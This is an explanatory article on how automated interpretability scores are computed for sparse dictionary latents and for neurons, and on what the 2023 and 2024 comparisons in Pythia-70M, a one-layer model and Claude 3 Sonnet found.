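# Automated interpretability scores: sparse dictionary latents compared with neurons

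## What is being compared, and how does a unit get an interpretability score?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the inner parts of another. Researchers pick a single unit inside the model under study, collect passages of text on which that unit is active, and have a second model write a short description of what the passages share. A language model that has the description, but no access to the unit, then predicts where the unit will be active in other text. The quality of those predictions becomes the unit's interpretability score. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure at OpenAI. Its appeal is that it can cover far more units than people could work through by hand. In an announcement under the same title, OpenAI released descriptions and scores, all produced by GPT-4, for the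 307,200 neurons of GPT-2.

Studies compare neurons, which are part of the model itself, with latents, which are part of a sparse dictionary. This dictionary is a second network that researchers train afterwards to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set. It requires computing time and reproduces the activations only approximately, so much of the case for it rests on the claim that its latents make more sense to a human reader than neurons do. Researchers use interpretability scores to quantify that claim, but the scores depend on which units a study picks and how it scores them.

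### Neurons and residual-stream channels

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its own contribution to the vector and passes the sum on. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions, here slightly simplified:

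$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention heads in the first addition carry information over from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block) works on each token separately, in two steps:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,h + b_{\text{out}}$$

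Each coordinate of $h$ is a neuron. Its activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, passed through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the neuron is active only when its weighted sum is positive. The second step projects all the neurons' activations back into the residual stream.

A residual-stream channel is one coordinate of $x$. Some papers also call channels neurons, but the two differ, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how with a thought experiment. If a vector such as a word embedding is multiplied by an arbitrary invertible matrix, and the weights that read it are multiplied by the inverse, the model behaves exactly as before, yet every coordinate now means something else. The network's design favors no particular set of axes, so there is no reason to expect a single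 channel to stand for anything. In the MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which singles those axes out and creates some incentive for meanings to align with them during training. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis. Channels are therefore an easier baseline for latents to outscore than neurons are.

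### Polysemanticity and superposition

Even with that incentive, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates polysemanticity with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, and adds that polysemanticity need not be a failure of training.

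The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which starts from the idea that a model represents features, meaning properties of the input such as "this is Korean", as directions in the space of activations. (Many papers also call a latent a "feature", a usage that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) defend in *Circuit Tracing*.) If a model uses more features than it has neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as an application of the pigeonhole principle. It adds that the number of features active at any one moment is typically far smaller than the number of neurons, which is itself far smaller than the total number of features.

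An $n$-dimensional space has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A small space can therefore represent many features, but they interfere: when one is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

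Neighbouring corners of the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each of its two neighbours and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ on the other two features. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. But if two non-neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, they nearly cancel, and each gives a reading of about 0.19 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are rarely active together. If the two dimensions were neurons, each would respond to at least four of the five features, which is polysemanticity.

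These are toy networks on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. The theory suggests that neurons may differ in how much they mix features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. A study that scores only very active neurons may therefore get different results from one that samples neurons at random.

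Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict one of four equally likely next tokens, each indicated by its own feature. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for the first two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron becomes polysemantic. A low score for neurons is therefore at most evidence of polysemanticity and does not show what caused it.

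### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the features are directions hidden among the neurons, one can try to recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this with an encoder and a decoder. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of latent activations,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one for each latent:

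$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researchers give up for that sparsity. The directions have length 1 because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without activating fewer latents, by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. Based on the superposition hypothesis, researchers hope that sparse latents are also interpretable, but the loss doesn't measure interpretability,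 so testing this takes a separate measurement.

A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than to reconstruct its own input, as Dunefsky and colleagues explain. A cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues use, reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

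### From activations to a description

The scoring pipeline is much the same for neurons and latents, since it needs only one number per token from each unit. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in full a version that anyone can run. They first run 10 million tokens of web text through the model and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they then select 40 passages of 32 tokens. A language model called the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B) receives these passages, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath, and describes the pattern in a sentence or so. Finally, a language model called the scorer has to apply that description to other passages.

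The explainer's description of a unit depends on which passages it receives. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a university course page by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 with the highest activations. Others, such as Bricken and colleagues, also include excerpts with weaker activations. Using only the strongest examples tends to produce clear descriptions that fit the strongest activations but miss the rest. Sampling from the whole range covers more, but the examples can have so little in common that the description is too vague to use.

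The choice of test passages matters as much. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises the common practice of checking a description only against the inputs that activate a neuron most. This check measures recall (whether the description covers the cases where the neuron fires) but not precision (whether inputs that fit the description activate the neuron), and it ignores weaker activations. A polysemantic neuron can therefore appear to have a single meaning if its strongest activations all share one theme.

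### Four kinds of score

The four scores that recur in the literature set the scorer different tasks.

| Score | What the scorer receives | What it answers | Range | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a description and a passage | how active the unit is on each token | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | a description and several whole passages | which passages activate the unit | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
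| Fuzzing | a description and passages with marked tokens | which passages have the right tokens marked | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Sort evaluation | top examples of two units and one new example | which unit the new example activates | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

**Simulation** is the original method of Bills and colleagues. For every token the scorer, which they call the simulator, assigns probabilities to the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the average under those probabilities is the predicted activation $s_t$. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the true activations $a_t$ over all tokens $t$ in the test passages:

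$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Because a correlation ignores scale, the simulator only has to match the pattern of the activations. Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. It misses one of the two activations and scores 0.75. OpenAI interprets a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

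Random text is a poor test of simulation because a unit that fires rarely may hardly fire in it. Bills and colleagues therefore also report "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages of highest activation with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht mention another reason for the mix, which is that it still allows a test of the method on a polysemantic neuron that may have no simple description of its whole behaviour. For the same reason, the mixed sample can give such a neuron too high a score.

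**Detection** drops the prediction of strengths. Paulo and colleagues treat the description as a classifier that should separate passages on which the unit is active from passages on which it is not. They argue that a latent is silent on so much text that knowing when it fires captures most of what there is to know. For each latent they use 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. The scorer gets five passages at a time in shuffled order and answers 1 or 0 for each. The score is the share of right answers:

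$$\text{detection} = \frac{\text{active passages accepted} + \text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all passages}}$$

With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues confirmed this by giving the scorer descriptions that belonged to no particular latent, and the median score was 0.51. Plain accuracy is misleading when the numbers are unequal. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, published an earlier version in July 2024 that used 50 active and 20 inactive passages per latent. A scorer that marked every passage as active would have been right 71% of the time, so the group reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive passages and gives that scorer 0.5.

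**Fuzzing** is detection at the level of tokens. Some tokens are marked in each passage, and the scorer predicts whether they fit the description. In EleutherAI's first version, every passage contained tokens that activated the unit. Five of every seven passages had those tokens marked. The other two had randomly chosen inactive tokens marked, with the number set to the average for correctly marked passages.

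Detection and fuzzing can give the same latent very different scores. Paulo and colleagues cite a latent in the model Gemma 2 9B whose description reads, in part, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a marked "is" fits the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, below chance, because almost any passage contains such a verb. Fuzzing is also easier than simulation in one respect, since the scorer doesn't have to find the active tokens. Another latent, described as firing on web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator failed to predict which part of the address the latent fires on.

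**The sort evaluation** comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The judge, a Claude model, is given the strongest examples of two units and one further example, and picks the unit that the further example is more likely to activate. The score is the share of correct answers. Because the task uses no written description, the score depends on the judge's ability to interpret the examples and not on an explainer's skill with words. Two units picked at random usually have little in common, while two related ones may be hard to tell apart. The difficulty therefore depends on the pairing, and a sort score of 0.8 does not mean the same thing as a detection score of 0.8. The same update describes a contrastive evaluation, in which the judge is given two sentences that differ, as far as possible, in a single concept and picks the one that activates the unit.

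### A worked example

For example, an explainer might describe a latent that fires on HTTP requests as "technical text about web requests". The scorer then uses this description to classify ten passages on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not. It accepts nine of the active passages and rejects seven of the inactive ones, wrongly accepting the other three because they contain other technical text. The detection score is $(9 + 7)/20 = 0.80$.

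A neuron might fire about equally often on HTTP requests and Korean text. If the passages with the highest activations are mostly HTTP requests, the explainer may describe only those. Suppose five of the ten active passages are Korean. The scorer rejects those five and accepts the other five. It also correctly rejects eight of the ten inactive passages, so the score is $(5 + 8)/20 = 0.65$.

The neuron did slightly better than the latent on the inactive passages, so its lower overall score comes entirely from the theme missing from its description. With half of the neuron's activity outside the description, even a flawless scorer would reach only $(5 + 10)/20 = 0.75$. Polysemanticity should therefore lower a score, because a short description tends to cover one theme and activity outside that theme counts as error.

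Yet the 0.65 depends partly on the explainer. If it had written "web requests or Korean text", the same neuron might have scored 0.80. The same thing happens with real latents. For one in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer was given only the strongest examples and described "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 0.93. EleutherAI also found that detection and fuzzing scores change with the size of the scoring model even when the description stays the same. An interpretability score therefore depends on the unit, the description and the scorer, and it reveals little about the unit unless the other two are held steady.

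Even a good score has limits as evidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-examined GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons with a stricter test of whether each neuron activates on all and only the inputs its description picks out. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. All four scores also concern when a unit is active, which can differ from how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the inputs that activate the latent follow no simple pattern, and its detection score was only 0.6. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that its meaning lies in its effect on the output, which these tests do not measure.

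### What makes a comparison head-to-head

In the example, the gap (the latent's score minus the neuron's) is 0.15. This is a difference of three passages out of twenty, too few to support a conclusion about one pair of units, so studies average over many. Averaging helps only if the kind of unit is the only difference between the two sides. A head-to-head comparison is a study that scores latents and neurons from the same model using the same explainer, scorer and text.

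Each of those conditions prevents a known distortion. OpenAI reports that its technique works poorly on larger models and that average scores rise with the explainer's capability, so a difference between a latent score from one paper and a neuron score from another may reflect only the choice of models. The text also affects which units fire and can therefore be included in the comparison. In one Gemma dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 15% never fired in Paulo and colleagues' sample of web text, compared with 1% when they used text closer to the dictionary's training data.

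Head-to-head comparisons can still differ in whether they take neurons at random or only the most active, and in whether they test on the strongest activations or the whole range. They can also compare MLP neurons with latents of a dictionary trained on the residual stream. The two sets of units then describe different vectors, so part of any gap in scores may come from where in the network each set was read.

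## What did the first comparisons, in small language models, find?

The first comparisons date from 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that latents outscored several alternatives in Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result for a one-layer model. Cunningham and colleagues mostly compared latents with the model's own residual-stream channels, while Bricken and colleagues compared them with the model's own MLP neurons.

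### A first attempt with a mixed result

Hoagy Cunningham had published a first version of the finding that summer in a forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* ("sparse coding" here means training a sparse dictionary). The post applied OpenAI's simulation method on a small scale. For each unit, GPT-4 read five 64-token passages from the 20 with the highest activation and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict activations on ten other passages, five strongly activating and five random, and the score covered all ten. Cunningham scored between 40 and 150 units per method.

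In Pythia-70M's layer 1 MLP, latents outscored both neurons and random directions. The dictionary had 2,048 latents, the same as the number of neurons in the MLP, so a difference in number can't explain the latents' higher scores. The scores were still modest. One latent scored 0.38 with a description that mentioned only the dollar sign. It also fired on pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have scored higher.

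Before the ReLU, the encoder adds an offset to each latent that is almost always negative, which turns weak readings into zeros. This gives latents an advantage unrelated to the direction they read. Cunningham tested whether the offset alone explained why latents outscored neurons. Latents still scored higher without it, and adding an offset of similar size to neurons and random directions hardly improved their scores. In this test, the directions seem to account for most of the latents' lead. The offset did matter on random passages, where the latents' activations could hardly be predicted without it.

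In the residual stream at layer 2, however, the average latent scored no higher than the average channel. Cunningham attributed this to scoring on a mix of top-activating and random passages. Some channels stay highly active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers, and a description like "numeric values, sequences, and lists" is enough to tell that passage from a random one.

A made-up example shows how this inflates the score. Suppose a channel's activations are 6, 8, 6 and 8 on four tokens of a top passage, and 0, 2, 0 and 2 on four tokens of a random passage. The scorer predicts 8 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second. The correlation over all eight tokens is 0.95, although the scorer predicted none of the variation within either passage.

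When Cunningham scored the top passages and the random passages separately, latents beat every baseline on both. He concluded that the null result was misleading, which is plausible because the post shows channels with a high correlation across passages and almost none within them. But he changed the scoring rule after seeing an unfavourable result, so this was weak evidence for latents until someone repeated the comparison with new dictionaries.

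### Pythia-70M, layer by layer

Cunningham and colleagues did that in the September paper, and extended the comparison to the whole model. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 channels, and the dictionaries in the main comparison had twice as many latents, 1,024 per layer. They kept the explainer, the scorer and the ten test passages per unit from the forum post. They used GPT-3.5 as the scorer because simulation needs the scorer's probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4.

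For each method, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units. They compared the latents with four baselines:

- the residual-stream channels, with negative activations set to zero;
- random directions, treated in the same way;
- the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most;
- the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are distributed as unlike a bell curve as possible.

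Latents scored well above the baselines in the early layers, but their lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they improved only minimally on the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues chart the average scores with 95% confidence intervals but don't give a number for the gap in the text.

They do print descriptions and scores for five latents from layer 1, the first five in the dictionary's arbitrary order.

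| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The five latents have an average score of 0.31. Five is a tiny sample, but none of them scores near 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considers most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour explained. "Highly interpretable" in the paper's title is best read as meaning more interpretable than the baselines.

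Cunningham and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the lead disappears in later layers, but the scores are not enough to tell them apart. Sparse autoencoders may work less well there, or the problem may lie in the measurement. Latents in later layers build on earlier ones and may represent more complex patterns. Many are also easier to describe by their effect on the output, which the explainer is not shown. For example, one latent in the final layer fires on text inside parentheses and makes the model more likely to close them.

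One objection the paper addresses is that mixing top and random passages makes the task too easy. On random passages alone, all scores fell considerably, but latents still beat the baselines, especially in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues think this version of the test underrates latents because they rarely fire strongly in only 640 tokens of random text per unit.

Another objection is that latents score well because few of them are active at once. PCA and ICA directions have no such limit, so Cunningham and colleagues tested versions of both that allowed only a fixed number of active directions per token, equal to the average number of active latents in a dictionary for the same layer. They found that this limit removed at most a small fraction of the latents' lead, but they did not apply it to the channels.

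Dictionary size had little effect on the scores, even when a dictionary had only half as many latents as there were channels. The advantage of a larger dictionary is that it reconstructs more of the activations, but the reconstruction still loses information that the channels contain. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) rose from 25 to 40.

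The channels scored no better than random directions. This fits the argument that the residual stream has no preferred axes, but it conflicts with the forum post, in which channels clearly beat random directions at layer 2. Channels were a weak baseline here, and whether they are a fair one is discussed later. ICA was the strongest competitor to the dictionary latents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ICA did well because it favours directions with lopsided activations, mostly low with occasional high values, and units of that kind tended to score slightly higher.

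The paper reports "mixed success" for the MLPs, where latents can be compared with actual neurons. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never fired on any text in the corpus. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might fire often enough to be scored, which would leave fewer usable latents than neurons. The early layers had a much larger share of live latents. Because the protocol skips any unit that varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 passages, the MLP scores describe only the latents that remained active after training.

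### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues concentrated on the MLP and used 8 billion activation vectors, while Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million. Bricken's model was tiny, with a single layer, 512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 channels. Because no layers follow the MLP, the effect of a neuron or latent on the output is almost linear and easy to calculate.

Before scoring the dictionary's 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues removed 168 dead latents, which never fired in 100 million examples, and 292 "ultralow density" latents, which fired on fewer than one example in a million. This left 3,636 latents, or 89% of the dictionary. They regard the ultralow-density latents as a by-product of training and found almost none of them interpretable, so excluding them raises the average score for latents.

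The share of such latents can be much larger. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model. He found no dead latents, but more than half belonged to a cluster that fired less than once in 10,000 tokens, a looser cut-off than Anthropic's. A comparison that excluded these latents would cover less than half of that dictionary.

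### Sampling across the activation range

Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had judged each unit too much by the examples that activated it most strongly. To avoid this, they divided the range from zero to a unit's highest activation into equal intervals and drew examples from each.

Including weaker examples makes even one of the clearest latents in the dictionary, a latent for Arabic script, look less specific. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. That share is 98% when the activation is above 5 and 25% when the latent is barely active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

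For the automated test, Claude 2 served as both explainer and scorer. It received the following examples for each unit:

| Type of example | For writing the description | For testing it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation interval | 10 | 6 |
| Twelve other intervals, two examples each | 24 | 24 |
| Random text | 5 | 10 |
| The unit's top tokens in other contexts | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 49 | 60 |

The examples in the last category catch descriptions that are too broad. If a latent fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning, the description must mention machine learning, because the test also contains "the" in other kinds of text. When writing the description, Claude also saw which output tokens the unit makes most and least likely. It did not have this information during the test, when it saw the 60 examples in random order and predicted a value from 0 to 9 for every token.

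Each example was nine tokens long, so a unit's score rests on 540 predictions. The score is the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation $r$ applied to ranks instead of values:

$$\rho = r\big(\text{rank}(a),\, \text{rank}(s)\big)$$

As before, $a$ and $s$ are the true and predicted activations. Tied values share the average of their ranks. In the earlier example, with true activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6 and predictions of 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the true ranks are 2, 2, 5, 2 and 4 and the predicted ranks are 2.5, 2.5, 5, 2.5 and 2.5. The Spearman correlation is 0.79 and the Pearson correlation is 0.75. In the experiment itself, the two correlations gave almost identical distributions.

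When Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually zero, the correlation was undefined, so Bricken and colleagues recorded a score of 0. This produces a visible bump at zero in their results.

Claude predicted latents significantly better than neurons. The paper shows the scores as two distributions, but its text gives no average for either, so there is no published figure to compare with those of later studies.

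### What happens when random text gets its natural weight

Half of the 60 test examples came from the activation intervals, so latents were active far more often in the test than in ordinary text. An appendix corrects for this with a method that Bricken and colleagues call importance scoring. Every token from a random example has a weight of 1. A token from activation interval $k$ has the weight

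$$w_k = p \cdot q_k$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all tokens on which the unit fires and $q_k$ is the share of those activations that fall in interval $k$. The out-of-context examples take the weight of the highest interval.

For latents, $p$ is typically between one in a million and one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, each token from an interval weighs at most 0.001. The ten random examples contain 90 tokens with a combined weight of 90, while the other 450 tokens have a combined weight of at most 0.45. Random text, in which the latent hardly fires, therefore determines at least 99.5% of the score.

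Under this weighting, many latents scored close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this is because neurons fire more often and so give the scorer something to predict. In the random examples, an average of 54% of a neuron's activations were zero, compared with 88% for a latent. (The remaining 12% is still far more activity than one would expect from units that fire on at most one token in a thousand.)

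Bricken and colleagues argue that the weighted score has its own bias. It rewards descriptions that give little information about when a latent fires, since predicting zero is nearly always right, and it penalizes false alarms severely. If a latent fires on only 0.1% of tokens, a description that wrongly covers 1% of all tokens produces ten false alarms for every real activation, even though it sounds fairly precise.

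The unweighted score measures how well a description matches a unit's activity on text chosen to contain plenty of that activity. The weighted score comes closer to measuring whether someone with only the description could spot the unit's activity in ordinary text, and for many latents they could not. Bricken and colleagues do not claim that latents keep their lead over neurons on the weighted score, so their main result applies only to the unweighted one.

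### Predicting output tokens

The second automated test asks what a unit does to the model's predictions. Every unit, when active, makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. In a one-layer model, a short calculation gives an approximation of these effects. Leaving out a normalisation step, the effect of latent $i$ on the scores of all possible next tokens is

$$\ell_i \approx W_U\, W_{\text{out}}\, d_i$$

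where $d_i$ is the latent's direction among the neurons, $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the neurons into the residual stream, and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

Claude received the description from the first test and 100 tokens. Fifty were random, and the other fifty ranked roughly 10th to 60th among the tokens that the unit promotes most. The test excluded the top tokens because Claude had already seen them when it wrote the description. For each token, Claude judged whether it would plausibly come next after the unit fired. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

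Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, which are 24 and 8 points above the 50% expected by chance. The median was 74% for latents and 53% for neurons. For at least half of the neurons, the description was almost useless for predicting the output, but a minority scored high enough to raise the average.

The result matters because the autoencoder learns only from the MLP's activations, and nothing in its training rewards latents for having a coherent effect on later computation. Claude had some of the promoted tokens when it wrote the description of inputs, so the test does not depend on that description alone, but the same was true for neurons. This is also the only automated comparison in either 2023 study with printed averages for both latents and neurons.

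### The blinded human check

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automated score, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, also rated 412 activation intervals from a sample of 162 latents and neurons, without being told which were which. For each unit, he formed a hypothesis about its meaning and then rated how well each interval agreed with it.

The scale went up to 14 points. He gave up to five points for how well the hypothesis matched the most active tokens, and up to three each for his confidence, for how specific the hypothesis was, and for how well it agreed with the output tokens that the unit promotes. In some cases where the match with the output tokens was imperfect, he could give a further point.

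The median score for latent intervals was 12. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues describe scores above 8 as quite interpretable, in their very subjective judgement. Latents also scored higher at high activations than at low ones, as the Arabic example suggests, possibly because a latent's direction is slightly off and the latent therefore also responds slightly to something else.

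A difference of 12 points on a 14-point scale is hard to explain by chance or small flaws in the rating. The main reservation is that the only rater, Jermyn, had helped write the rating scale and had a stake in the result. Someone familiar with dictionary latents may also recognise one from its examples, even without a label. The 412 intervals are not all independent, because several can come from the same unit. The check supports the automated results on the direction of the gap, but the size of the gap would be more convincing with raters from outside the project.

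### Latents from a scrambled model

A sparse autoencoder could find patterns in the text itself, whether or not the model has learned anything from them. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which removed what the model had learned in training. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations and scored the latents as before.

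On the automated activation test, the scrambled model's median latent scored higher than the real model's. Many of the scrambled model's latents fired on only one token, which made them easy to describe and predict. Bricken and colleagues counted a latent as "single token" if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its top examples. Among the remaining latents, those of the real model scored higher, and those of the scrambled model scored about as poorly as neurons.

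The other two tests distinguished the real model from the scrambled one. On the output test, the scrambled model's latents stayed at 50%, unsurprisingly, because their effects on the output were random. Jermyn also rated the real model higher, partly because his scale takes output tokens into account.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) later examined the problem in Pythia models of many sizes, randomising the weights in several ways. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reports that in many settings the usual metrics did not distinguish a trained model from a random one.

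A latent can thus have a high activation score even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. The comparison with neurons still holds, since latents were easier to describe in both cases, but one can conclude less from it. The activation scores show that a dictionary yields units with simple descriptions, while the output test is better evidence that those units have something to do with how the model works.

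### How the two designs compare

The two studies agree on the direction of the gap, but they differ in almost every choice that affects its size.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M, six layers | a one-layer transformer |
| Main baseline | 512 residual-stream channels | 512 MLP neurons |
| Main dictionary | 1,024 latents per layer, trained on the residual stream | 4,096 latents, trained on MLP activations |
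| Explainer and scorer | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 for both |
| Test text per unit | 10 passages of 64 tokens | 60 examples of 9 tokens |
| Choice of test text | half strongly activating, half random | half from across the activation range, the rest random or out of context |
| Score | correlation of activations | correlation of ranks |
| Other evidence on interpretability | case studies of selected latents | output-token test and blinded rating |

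Each study used the same explainer, scorer and source of text for latents and for the model's own units. The main dictionaries also took their input from the same vector as the units they were compared with, so neither gap comes from comparing different places in the network.

Latents fire much less often than neurons or channels, and this difference in sparsity alone can make a unit easier or harder to score, depending on how much random text the test contains. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for part of this with their limited versions of PCA and ICA. Bricken and colleagues had no baseline of neurons made as sparse as latents, so their results don't show how much of the gap such neurons would close.

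The studies overlap directly only on MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues could score 89% of the latents in their MLP dictionary, while Cunningham and colleagues lost a large part of theirs in the middle and later layers. The best-supported result of 2023 therefore concerns the MLP layer of a one-layer model. For deeper models, the evidence was strong mainly in the early residual stream, where the latents were compared only with channels and other simple decompositions.

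## Does the gap appear in Anthropic's larger models?

Latents also outscored neurons in the larger models that Anthropic studied next, although the published text gives the direction of the gap but not its size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) compared latents with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared neurons with two kinds of transcoder as part of their work on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both studies used MLP neurons as the baseline, so they provide evidence on whether latents outscore actual neurons in a deep model, which the 2023 studies left open.

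### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

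In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never activated, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Most latents in a random sample from the largest dictionary would therefore be impossible to score.

The dictionaries also missed some concepts. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Scores for individual latents don't reflect such omissions, so a dictionary can score higher than neurons and still give an incomplete account of the model.

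### Latents that match no single neuron

A dictionary trained on the residual stream could just rediscover neurons from earlier layers, because every MLP adds its output to the stream. Training it would then be pointless, since researchers could read those neurons directly. To test whether this had happened, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary and calculated the Pearson correlation of each latent with every neuron in the preceding layers.

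For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. At 0.3, a linear prediction from the neuron explains 9% of the variance in the latent's activations ($0.3^2 = 0.09$). Templeton and colleagues also read examples for some random latents and their best-matching neurons, and found almost no resemblance in meaning between the two. The latents did not correlate strongly with any residual-stream channel either.

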